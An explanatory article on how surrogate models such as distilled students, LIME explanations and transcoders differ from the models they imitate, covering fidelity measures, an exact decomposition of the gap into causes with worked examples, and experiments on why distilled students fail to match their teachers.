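# Why surrogate models differ from the models they stand in for, and how the gap is decomposed

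## What is a surrogate model, and how is its distance from the original measured?

A surrogate model is a simpler model that people fit to imitate another, called the original here, which may take too much computation to run or be too complicated to understand. Engineers use the word for a fast emulator of a slow simulation, such as one of fluid flow. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish this sense from the one common in explainable machine learning, where a surrogate is an interpretable proxy for a trained model. The originals discussed here are all trained models, and people want surrogates of them both to save computation and to make them easier to understand.

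Some gap between the two models nearly always remains. Studying its causes requires first choosing a way to measure it, and the right measure depends on what the surrogate is for.

### Layers, activations and logits

Most of the original models discussed here are neural networks. A network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A layer's outputs on a given input are its activations. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a plain stack of such layers.

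Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while MLP layers work on one token at a time. Both read from the residual stream and add their results back into it.

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

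pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model does the same, treating each possible next token as a class.

"Feature" has two meanings in this literature. In work on tables and images, it is usually an input variable, such as a patient's temperature or a patch of pixels. In work on the insides of language models, it is a direction in activation space that researchers hope corresponds to a concept. The feature's activation measures how strongly it is present on a given token.

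### Three surrogates and what people want from them

In distillation, as *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes it, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large network (the teacher) outputs on a set of inputs. During training, both networks divide their logits by a "temperature" above 1, which flattens the probabilities. At temperature 4, the logits 2, 1 and 0 give 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, so the classes that came second and third count for more. The usual aim is a model that takes less computation to run. Someone who wants a classifier on a phone cares mainly that the student classifies well, and copying the teacher is a means to that end. But people also distil to carry over a large model's robustness or well-calibrated uncertainty, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021),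 and then the copying itself matters.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu for a particular patient. LIME varies the patient's record, collects the original model's predictions on the variants and fits a weighted linear model to them, with more weight on variants close to the real record. The resulting explanation shows the doctor that sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. This surrogate only needs to match the original near that one patient, even if it is badly wrong about everybody else. Ribeiro and colleagues note that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity.

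A transcoder stands in for a single MLP layer inside a transformer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations, where x is the input to the MLP layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is much longer than x, but a penalty in training keeps most of its entries at zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and the output is a sum of the few active features' vectors. One transcoder feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, responded most to tokens like "kowski" and "chenko", the endings of Eastern European surnames. A transcoder is meant to trace the original's internal steps, so it fails if it leads to the right final output by some other route.

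All three cases fit one definition. Write f for the original, g for the surrogate, Q for a distribution of inputs and d for a discrepancy measure, a number that scores one mismatch. Then:

gap = average of d(f(x), g(x)) over inputs x drawn from Q

Fidelity is closeness in this sense, and the gap (or infidelity) is the shortfall. A fidelity figure is incomplete without its Q, because the same LIME surrogate can have high fidelity around one patient and low fidelity across the hospital. Task risk, by contrast, is a model's expected error against the true answers y. For the surrogate g, it is the average of loss(g(x), y), which does not involve the original model f.

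### The usual scores

The simplest score for classifiers is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which both models put the same class first:

agreement = (number of inputs where the top classes coincide) / n

If student and teacher pick the same class for nine images out of ten, agreement is 0.9. Stanton and colleagues used this score for distilled students, and so does *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which again found it below 100% throughout. Agreement can be inflated when one class is much more common than the others. If the original labels 95 scans in 100 "healthy", a surrogate that outputs "healthy" for every scan reaches 95% agreement. One remedy, listed in a catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, is to compute fidelity separately for each class.

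Agreement also throws away everything below the top class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses all the probabilities. With p for the original's and q for the surrogate's:

KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the three terms with natural logarithms are 0.236, −0.081 and −0.069, which sum to about 0.085. Swapping p and q gives 0.092, so the order matters. With the original first, the sum grows very large when the surrogate gives almost no probability to a class that is likely under the original. Student models are commonly trained on this same quantity. *Knowledge Distillation with Refined Logits* (2024) writes the classical distillation loss as the KL divergence between the temperature-softened probabilities, multiplied by the square of the temperature.

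Agreement and KL divergence can rank surrogates in opposite orders. In the example just given, both models put the first class on top, so they agree. If the original instead gives (0.51, 0.49) and the surrogate gives (0.49, 0.51), they disagree on the top class, though the KL divergence is only 0.0008, about a hundredth of the earlier figure. The first surrogate is therefore better for someone who uses only the top label, but worse for someone who relies on the probabilities.

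For LIME and its relatives the usual score is R-squared, computed over the perturbed neighbours zᵢ of the input under explanation:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the original's mean output over the neighbours, and LIME's closeness weights can multiply each term. Suppose the original gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 at four equally weighted neighbours, and the fitted line gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The squared errors sum to 0.04 and the squared deviations from the mean of 0.5 sum to 0.24, so R² is about 0.83. A value of 1 means a perfect fit. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explain in *s-LIME* that a surrogate with an R² of 0 is no better than the best constant, and one with a negative R² is worse. The score is still used, for example in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which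 attaches a local R² to each LIME explanation of its energy models, with 5,000 perturbed samples per explanation by default.

R² figures from different papers are not always comparable. *LIMIS* (2019), which proposes a rival local method, evaluates each local surrogate only at the input it explains and pools the results over a test set. Its R² therefore measures many surrogates at one point each, whereas the local R² above measures one surrogate at many points. *LAMP* (2025), which fits local linear surrogates to language models, notes that removing predictors can never raise R², so a longer explanation has an advantage even if its predictors are no better chosen. R² also depends on how much the original's probabilities vary. An error of 0.01 at every neighbour is trivial if those probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9, but it gives an R² of 0 if they deviate by only 0.01 from their mean. This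 may partly explain why *LAMP* found higher R² where the original's probabilities were in the middle of their range, since they have the most room to vary there.

Transcoders imitate a layer's output, which is a list of numbers, and the standard score is the normalised mean squared error (MSE):

normalised MSE = (mean squared error of the surrogate) / (mean squared error of always predicting the mean activation)

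A surrogate's normalised error is its total squared error divided by that of a baseline that always predicts the mean output. This ratio is 1 − R² extended to vectors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports errors this way, and *ProtSAE* (2025) does the same for protein language models. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 1) on one token and (1, 3) on another. The mean is (2, 2), so the baseline's squared errors sum to 4. A transcoder that predicts (3, 2) and (1, 3) has a total squared error of 1, so its normalised error is 0.25.

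A small error inside the network can still lead to a large one at the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a normalised error of about 11.5% for its largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model. When this transcoder replaced all of the model's MLP layers at once, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it included only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

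The last common score is the rise in cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next). Dunefsky and colleagues measure the intact model's cross-entropy on a large body of text, replace one MLP layer with its transcoder, measure again and take the difference. If the intact model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 and the altered one gives it 0.4, the cross-entropy on that token goes from 0.693 to 0.916, a rise of 0.223.

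People report the rise in loss when a surrogate replaces the original model as a fidelity score, but it is a difference between two task risks, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in one place and rises from 0.4 to 0.5 in another, the average rise in loss is zero even though the outputs differ in both places. The KL divergence between the two models' outputs is positive wherever they differ, so these differences can't cancel. Gao and colleagues measured both the rise in loss and the KL divergence.

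Many papers rescale the rise into "loss recovered", where 100% means no rise and 0% means as bad as setting the layer's output to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (CE with surrogate − CE intact) / (CE with zeros − CE intact)

With an intact loss of 2.0, a loss of 12.0 after zeroing and 2.2 with the surrogate, the score is 98%. The large loss after zeroing inflates this score. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (a close relative of the transcoder that reconstructs an activation from a few features) with 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When they spliced its reconstructions into the residual stream, it scored 98.2%, but the resulting loss was what one would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor surrogate scores well by comparison. Dunefsky and colleagues used a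 milder worst case for their transcoders, replacing the MLP layer's output with its mean.

### The same answers, the right answers, the same computation

A single fidelity score can fail to distinguish whether the surrogate gives the same answers as the original, whether its answers are correct, and whether it computes them the way the original does.

Where the original is wrong, a surrogate cannot match both its answer and the correct one. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. A surrogate that corrected this would have had lower task risk but been useless as an explanation of the classifier. In distillation, however, it can be better to favour the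 correct answer. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* notes that small models typically cannot match the teacher exactly, and that erring towards the correct answer helps.

Researchers disagree about how closely copying and task performance are related, partly because they measure copying differently. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* measured top-1 agreement and found a strong positive correlation between it and the gain from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured word overlap and similarity of meaning between texts written by teacher and student language models, and found that these correlated only weakly with the student's performance.

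Two classifiers with high accuracy must agree on many inputs, even if they were trained separately on different data and neither imitated the other. Suppose their accuracies are 75% and 95% on the same test set, where each input has one correct label. The first is wrong on 25% of inputs and the second on 5%, so both give the correct label, and thus agree, on at least 70%. In general, classifiers with accuracies a and b must agree on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of inputs. For example, two 95% models must agree on at least 90%.

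Accuracy also sets a ceiling on agreement. Stanton and colleagues, who give the 75% and 95% example, add a third model with 55% accuracy. It can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of inputs, because the 95% model is right and the 55% model is wrong on at least 40%. Ranked by agreement, the 75% model looks like the better copy of the 95% model, even though no copying took place.

As a control, they distil one student from the teacher and another, by the identical procedure, from an independently trained teacher, then compare how well each student agrees with the first teacher. If the two agreement rates are close, the first student agrees with its teacher because both are good at the task. A check that takes less compute is to count agreement only on inputs that the original model gets wrong, where a surrogate can match it only by making the same mistake.

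Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs cannot settle whether the surrogate computes its answers the same way as the original. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop gives the same output for every n as one that evaluates n(n + 1)/2. Similarly, trained models with nearly the same accuracy often rely on different features and structures, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*).

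A surrogate can match the original model's output without using the same mechanisms, and this problem is acute for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues can add corrections that make their substitute model's output exactly equal to the original's on a chosen prompt, but they warn that this does not guarantee the same mechanisms. So they change an internal activation in both models and compare the downstream effects. They call the extent to which these effects match mechanistic faithfulness. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows how mechanistic faithfulness can fail in a toy network whose true circuit is known. Transcoders that write to several layers at once replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits while still matching the network's behaviour.

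## How can the gap be written as a sum of causes?

A fidelity score does not show how to improve a surrogate. A more flexible surrogate, different fitting data or longer training might each close most of the gap or none of it. To find how much each limitation contributes to the gap, researchers compare the trained surrogate with a series of better ones that they could in principle have obtained, and measure how much the gap shrinks at each step.

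### The basic identity

Take an original that squares its input, f(x) = x², and a surrogate that has to be a straight line. Somebody fits the line on inputs spread evenly over [0,1], the fitting distribution P, and then uses it on inputs spread evenly over [1,2], the deployment distribution Q. The discrepancy measure is squared error. Write G(h) for the gap of a surrogate h on Q, and consider four surrogates:

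- g_Q, the permitted surrogate with the smallest gap on Q
- g_P, the permitted surrogate with the smallest gap on P
- g_n, the permitted surrogate that best fits a training sample of n inputs from P
- g, the surrogate that training actually produced

The gap of g is then:

G(g) = G(g_Q) + [G(g_P) − G(g_Q)] + [G(g_n) − G(g_P)] + [G(g) − G(g_n)]

These terms are, in order, the class limit, the distribution mismatch, the estimation error and the optimisation error. Every gap on the right except G(g) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only G(g) remains. The identity therefore holds for any discrepancy measure, including disagreement on the top predicted class.

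In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet added optimisation error to an older split of error into class limit (which they call approximation error) and estimation error. They considered ordinary learning, which uses one distribution throughout and takes as its benchmark the best possible predictor of the true answers, which still makes errors if those answers are noisy. A surrogate's target is the output of a fixed function, the original model, so the original is the benchmark. Its gap is zero, and there is no noise to subtract.

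In the example, the best line on [0,1] is x − 1/6. Its slope is 1 because the covariance of x and x² equals the variance of x (both are 1/12), and its intercept is −1/6 because the line passes through the point of means, (1/2, 1/3). Its mean squared gap is 1/180. The best line on [1,2] is 3x − 13/6, and its mean squared gap there is also 1/180, because the second derivative of x² is constant.

On [1,2], the line x − 1/6 has a gap of 241/180, or about 1.339. Of this, 1/180 is class limit and 240/180, or 4/3, is mismatch. The mismatch can also be calculated directly. The line differs from the best line on [1,2] by 2x − 2, and the average of (2x − 2)² over that interval is 4/3. This shortcut works because the best line's error is uncorrelated with every other line. For most other classes and discrepancy measures, the mismatch has to be found by subtracting the class limit from the total gap.

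Now suppose the training sample contains only the inputs 0 and 1. The line x fits both perfectly. Suppose also that training stops early, at 0.9x.

| Surrogate | Line | Gap on [0,1] | Gap on [1,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on [1,2] | 3x − 13/6 | 1.339 | 0.006 |
| Best on [0,1] | x − 1/6 | 0.006 | 1.339 |
| Best on the sample | x | 0.033 | 1.033 |
| Result of training | 0.9x | 0.020 | 1.340 |

On [1,2], the four terms are 0.006, 1.333, −0.306 and 0.307, which sum to 1.340. The trained line is about as bad as the ideal line for [0,1], but only because the last two terms, the estimation and optimisation errors, happen to nearly cancel.

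### Which terms can be negative, and which can anyone measure?

The class limit cannot be negative, because a discrepancy is never negative. The mismatch cannot be negative either, because no permitted surrogate has a smaller discrepancy on Q than g_Q. Estimation error cannot be negative on the fitting distribution, where g_P is by definition the best permitted surrogate, but it can be negative on any other distribution. In the example, the tiny sample raised the gap on [0,1] by 0.028 and lowered it on [1,2] by 0.306.

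Optimisation error can be negative even on the fitting distribution. Bottou and Bousquet let training stop within a tolerance ρ of the lowest training error, and ρ is never negative. But they define optimisation error by the expected error on new inputs, which can fall even when training error rises. Stopping at 0.9x gives a training error of 0.005, compared with zero for x, but reduces the gap on [0,1] from 0.033 to 0.020. Finishing the training would therefore make the surrogate worse on [0,1] and better on [1,2].

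All four terms depend on at least one ideal surrogate. For straight lines and squared error, a formula gives that surrogate. For a neural network, nobody can compute g_P or g_Q, because doing so would take unlimited data and a guarantee that the weights found are the best possible. Even g_n often can't be computed, since finding the global minimum of the training error is often intractable, as Brown and Ali (2024) point out in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*.

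People can measure the gap only for surrogates they actually have, and each measurement gives only an upper bound on the class limit. Suppose a student has a gap of 0.30 in deployment, and a second student of the same size, trained on deployment inputs, has a gap of 0.05. The class limit is then at most 0.05, so the other terms together account for at least 0.25 of the first student's gap. If the second student also had a gap of 0.30, we could conclude very little, because the class might be too simple or both training runs might have failed.

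Estimation error is the easiest to reduce, because the original model can label as many new inputs as computing time allows. For classifiers of limited complexity, the error of the one that best fits the training data converges to the lowest error possible in its class as the data grow. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) applies this standard result to interpretable models. More data from P does not reduce the mismatch, however.

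### Task risk needs a cross-term

Suppose now that the true answer on [0,1] is x, while the original model is still x². The original's task risk is the average of (x² − x)², which is 1/30. The surrogate, the line x − 1/6, is always off by 1/6, so its task risk is 1/36. The surrogate does the task better than the original because it copies the original imperfectly. A perfect copy would also have a task risk of 1/30.

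The gap and the original's task risk do not add up to the surrogate's task risk. In units of 1/180, they are 1 and 6, while the surrogate's task risk is 5. The missing piece appears when one expands the square, with y for the true answer:

(g − y)² = (g − f)² + (f − y)² + 2(g − f)(f − y)

The last part, the cross-term, averages −2/180, so the sum is (1 + 6 − 2)/180 = 5/180. The cross-term is negative when the surrogate tends to differ from the original in the direction of the truth. Here the original lies below the true answer throughout the interval, and the line lies above the original in the middle, where the original is most wrong. If the differences had been in the opposite direction, the same gap of 1/180 would have made the surrogate worse at the task than the original. How often real student models benefit in this way has to be measured by experiment.

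### Other exact splits of the same number

Dziugaite and colleagues treat requiring interpretability as restricting the choice to a subset of the permitted models. This restriction can raise the class limit but never lower it. However, it may lower the estimation error by more than it raises the class limit, so an interpretable model can be more accurate than an unrestricted one trained on the same data.

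The restriction can also make training harder. One example is a short logical formula that joins three conditions with "or", where each condition is a list of requirements joined with "and". Such a formula may fit the data perfectly, but no efficient algorithm can find it in general unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. A longer formula that computes the same thing is easy to learn. The class limit is zero for both formulas, so the short, readable one fails because of optimisation error.

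They also split the risk into the lowest achievable training error, an optimisation error measured on the training data, and the difference between true error and training error. For the line 0.9x on [0,1], these parts are 0, 0.005 and 0.015, which sum to its gap of 0.020. The basic identity splits the same gap into a class limit of 0.0056, an estimation error of 0.0278 and an optimisation error of −0.0133. The two optimisation errors have opposite signs because they are defined differently, and both are correct. The split based on training error is easier to measure, but it doesn't show the class limit, since its first part is zero here even though no line can match a parabola.

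People also confuse the class limit with the bias in the well-known split of expected error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the average model you would get by fitting to many different samples, and variance is the scatter of the individual models around that average. Brown and Ali prove that bias equals the class limit plus a further term, which can be negative because the average may lie outside the permitted class. Their example is a regression stump, a function that takes one value below a threshold and another above it. The average of two stumps with different thresholds has two steps, so it is not a stump, and it can fit better than any stump. When they grew regression trees on synthetic data, the bias dropped to zero beyond a depth of 6, although the best possible tree still had some error. Averaging surrogates over many training runs can therefore make the class limit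 look smaller than it is.

The bias–variance split is also less general than the basic identity. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) proves that the split works for Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes squared error and KL divergence. Each measures how far a convex curve rises above one of its tangents. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) note in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that, under mild conditions, no other losses allow the split. Top-1 disagreement is not a Bregman divergence, so it can't be divided this way.

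### Identities and upper bounds

Some well-known results look like decompositions but are upper bounds. An upper bound guarantees that the error is no larger than a certain sum, while the parts of that sum may be far larger than the error itself. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved several for classifiers with two classes. The simplest is:

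error on Q ≤ error on P + divergence between P and Q + difference in the correct labels

The divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It ranges from 0 to 2, and it is 2 for [0,1] and [1,2], which share only a single point.

The bound can be applied to the running example by turning both models into classifiers. The original outputs "yes" when x² exceeds 1/4, and the surrogate outputs "yes" when x − 1/6 exceeds 1/4. They disagree only between 5/12 and 1/2, which is 1/12 of the inputs in [0,1]. On [1,2] both always output "yes", so the gap there is zero. The bound on that gap is 1/12 + 2 + 0, or about 2.08, though an error rate can never exceed 1. Distribution mismatch contributes the 2, which is 96% of the bound, but the actual gap is zero, so the bound's terms can't be read as shares of the gap.

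Ben-David and colleagues also give a tighter version of the bound. It counts only sets of inputs on which two permitted classifiers could disagree, halves the resulting divergence, and adds the lowest combined error that a single permitted classifier can achieve on P and Q. If the permitted classifiers are all thresholds on x, that lowest combined error is zero, because a threshold at 1/2 reproduces the original. But thresholds at 0 and at 1 disagree on almost all of [0,1] and nowhere on [1,2], so half the divergence is 1 and the bound is about 1.08, which is still uninformative.

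One can estimate the tighter divergence in these bounds without labels from the deployment distribution, by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. This is useful in ordinary learning but matters less for surrogates, because anyone who has deployment inputs and access to the original can run the original on those inputs and measure the gap directly. The bound is mainly of interest when the original is no longer available or costs too much to run.

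Bottou and Bousquet start from an exact identity and then switch to bounds, because they want to know how the terms shrink with more data and computation. For a fixed class of linear models with d parameters and n examples, their bound has the form:

error ≤ c × (class limit + ((d/n) log(n/d))^α + ρ)

The exponent α lies between 1/2 and 1, and c is an unspecified constant, so the formula can't give each cause's share of the gap. It does help decide how to allocate computing time. When time is scarcer than data, it is better to process more examples and minimise the training error less precisely. Of the four algorithms compared, the two that update on one example at a time are the worst at minimising training error but reach a low expected error soonest. Time is often the scarcer resource in surrogate fitting, because the original model can supply more labels than there is time to train on.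 However, the analysis assumes convex losses, so it does not automatically apply to neural networks.

### Shares depend on the order of repairs

Even an exact split does not settle how much each cause is to blame. The basic identity measures mismatch while the surrogate is still a line, and charges whatever is left to the class. One could equally well enlarge the class first. A quadratic surrogate fitted on [0,1] finds x² exactly, and x² is also correct on [1,2]. The gaps on [1,2] are then:

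| | Straight lines only | Quadratics allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on [0,1] | 241/180 | 0 |
| Fitted on [1,2] | 1/180 | 0 |

The gap can be correctly divided in two ways, depending on which change is made first. If we refit on [1,2] and then allow quadratics, mismatch accounts for 240/180 and the class for 1/180. If we allow quadratics first, the class accounts for all 241/180 and mismatch for nothing.

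*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) addresses the same problem in explaining changes in the distribution of a quantity such as a retailer's stock level. The method replaces the old mechanisms in a causal model with the new ones, one at a time, and the effect of each replacement depends on which were made before it. It therefore uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each cause's effect over all possible orders. In the running example, in units of 1/180, the Shapley value is (1 + 241)/2 = 121 for the class and (240 + 0)/2 = 120 for mismatch.

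Shapley shares always sum to the total and do not depend on an arbitrary order, but they are a poor guide to repair. A near-even division suggests that both problems need fixing, when fixing either one alone removes at least 99.5% of the gap. The four gaps in the table are more useful than any division of the first gap, although the table becomes unmanageable with many causes because n causes require 2ⁿ surrogates.

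Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to explain why a model's performance changes between two environments, and show that this also requires knowing which variables cause which. Their example is a model that predicts Y as φX. In one scenario, Y causes X and the average of Y shifts from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other, X causes Y and the average of X makes the same shift. The expected squared error changes by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases, but the correct attribution is to Y in the first and to X in the second. Surrogates avoid part of this difficulty because the original model computes its output from its input, so the causal direction between them is known. The difficulty remains when dividing the mismatch among several input variables that influence one another.

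### The Dead Salmons framework

The gap must be well chosen before it is split into causes, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses that choice. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for testing many regions at once. The paper collects similar results from AI, in which popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

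It proposes to treat every explanation as a surrogate, fitted for a task with three parts. The query distribution μ contains the questions that the surrogate should answer. The admissible class contains the permitted explanations, such as linear models or small subnetworks. The discrepancy measure D scores each answer. The quantity to minimise is:

L(e) = average of D(the original's answer to q, the surrogate e's answer to q) over queries q from μ

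The gap as defined so far is the special case in which every query is for the original's output on some input x. Queries can also be about interventions, such as what the original would output if we set an internal activation to a certain value. With such queries, L can cover mechanism as well as behaviour.

The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the analysis lacks a statistical correction.
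- Misspecification: even the best admissible explanation fits poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the number is correct, but it measures something other than what the researcher asserts.

The basic identity covers the first two causes, misspecification and estimation error. Misspecification is the class limit, and the paper's broad notion of estimation error includes the optimisation error. The other two causes can be present even when every term of the identity is zero.

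Non-identifiability arises if we change the original to x₁ × x₂ and the two inputs are always equal on the fitting data, each spread evenly over [0,1]. The lines x₁ − 1/6 and x₂ − 1/6 then both have a gap of 1/180, as does any weighted average of them. The first line explains the output using only x₁ and the second using only x₂, but the identity gives the same terms for both. Preferring the shorter explanation doesn't help, because they are equally short. If the inputs instead vary independently, there is a unique best linear surrogate, x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4.

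The paper also recommends richer queries for networks in which several pathways can each produce the output. If some admissible explanation answers every query perfectly, adding queries can reduce the number of perfect explanations but not increase it. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, and competing circuits may still answer perfectly after many interventions.

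An experiment in the paper illustrates the mismatch between measurement and claim. It uses probes, simple classifiers that try to read some property off a network's activations. Probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, recognised whether film reviews were positive much better than chance at every layer. The paper then repeats the procedure on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculates:

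p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

By this test, no layer of the trained model was distinguishable from the random copies on sentiment, so the probe accuracies, though correct, were not evidence that BERT had learned to represent it. For parts of speech, the middle layers did beat the random copies. The test takes little compute, since 20 random copies are enough to allow a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048.

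The paper's list does not include distribution mismatch. Quoting the gap of 1/180 from [0,1] as the line's fidelity on [1,2] misuses the measurement. Once someone states the deployment distribution and measures the gap on it, the mismatch becomes an ordinary term of the identity.

The paper answers five alternative views. One is that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper replies that many of the better methods so far, such as random baselines and probes of limited capacity, were statistical remedies that people introduced case by case. That is true, but it does not show that a general framework would have produced them sooner. The paper has a stronger answer to realists, who think that a network implements one particular algorithm. They need evidence that singles out that algorithm, which is what identifiability means.

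Others would choose the simplest of several equally good explanations. The paper accepts simplicity as a limit on which explanations are admissible, but notes that several candidates often remain, as with x₁ and x₂. Another proposal is to treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, with no causal claims. The paper considers this adequate for questions about behaviour, but not for claims that a particular component carries out a particular step. Pragmatists judge explanations by their usefulness. The paper agrees, but notes that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no random baseline or estimate of uncertainty.

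Researchers choose the task themselves, so they may pick queries or a class that favour a preferred explanation. The framework only requires them to disclose the choice. The paper also asks them to report the residual risk, defined as the lowest L in the admissible class. For most classes this is the same uncomputable ideal as the class limit, so in practice they can report only the risk of the best explanation they found. The paper excludes exploratory work, studies of what human readers understand, and systems without a fixed input distribution. The last exclusion rules out surrogates whose deployment inputs keep changing, unless somebody restates the task each time the inputs change.

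## Why do distilled students fail to match their teachers?

Distillation is useful for testing explanations of the gap because researchers can remove one possible cause in advance. In self-distillation, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could match the teacher exactly by having the same weights, and the class limit is zero. Students still fail to copy their teachers in this setting, which leaves the data and the training as possible causes.

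### The distillation loss

Let z_t and z_s be the teacher's and student's logits on one input, and let σⱼ(z/τ) be the probability that softmax gives class j after dividing the logits by the temperature τ. The standard loss is:

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_KD

L_KD = −τ² Σⱼ σⱼ(z_t/τ) log σⱼ(z_s/τ)

L_label is the cross-entropy on the true labels, and α is its weight. L_KD differs from the earlier KL-based loss only by a constant that depends on the teacher.

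The slope of L_KD with respect to the student's logit j is τ(σⱼ(z_s/τ) − σⱼ(z_t/τ)). Suppose the teacher's logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the student's are all 1. At temperature 1 the slopes are −0.33, 0.09 and 0.24. At temperature 4 they are −0.34, 0.03 and 0.32, close to one third of the differences between the student's and teacher's logits (−1, 0 and 1). At high temperatures, then, the loss behaves like squared error on the logits, and every class counts equally. The factor τ² in the loss keeps the slopes from shrinking as the temperature rises.

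Temperature matters most when the teacher is very confident. In the best-known experiments, the image networks put nearly all their probability on one class for each training image. At temperature 1, a student trained on the average of three such networks did no better than a student trained on one, because the three differed in the tiny probabilities they gave the other classes.

### Is the student too small?

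Stanton and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause of low fidelity by ruling out possible explanations one at a time, and most later work on the question starts from their results. In their main experiments they set α to 0 because they wanted the student to copy the teacher as closely as possible.

The first experiment was a case where distillation works. The teacher, a small five-layer network called LeNet-5, was trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and reached about 85% accuracy. A student with the same architecture learned from the teacher's outputs on all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 700,000 more from a related collection. It agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images and matched its accuracy.

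The same recipe failed on a harder task, sorting the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. Teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, so the student could have matched its teacher exactly. Adding up to 50,000 synthetic images raised their agreement, but they still agreed on less than 80% of test images.

Self-distillation does not rule out limited capacity as the cause when the teacher is an ensemble (several networks whose probabilities are averaged), because a single network may be unable to represent the average. Stanton and colleagues therefore tried making the student deeper, which raised test agreement by at most 3%. Students also matched larger ensembles more closely, whereas limited capacity would be expected to make larger ensembles harder to match. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, agreement was 85.5% with a single teacher and 88.4%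 with an ensemble of five. On film reviews, it was 86.5% and 90.8%.

Capacity does matter for very small students. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers 30 teacher-student pairs that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by particle collisions. On average, distillation more than halved the student's KL divergence from the teacher. It helped much less for students with fewer than about 16,000 parameters, and a transformer with 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without.

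### Is it the wrong data?

A student might match its teacher on every training input and still differ on others, because the teacher's outputs on the training inputs do not determine its outputs elsewhere. Stanton and colleagues call this an identifiability problem. It appears in the basic identity as estimation error and distribution mismatch.

If this were the main cause, more varied inputs should increase agreement a great deal. With a teacher of five ResNet-56 networks, ordinary random crops and flips gave 84.5% test agreement at temperature 4. Mixup, which blends two images and uses the teacher's output on the blend as the target, was the best alternative and reached about 86%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 mattered more than most changes of data, although it adds no new inputs. Images of random noise and photographs of house numbers reduced agreement.

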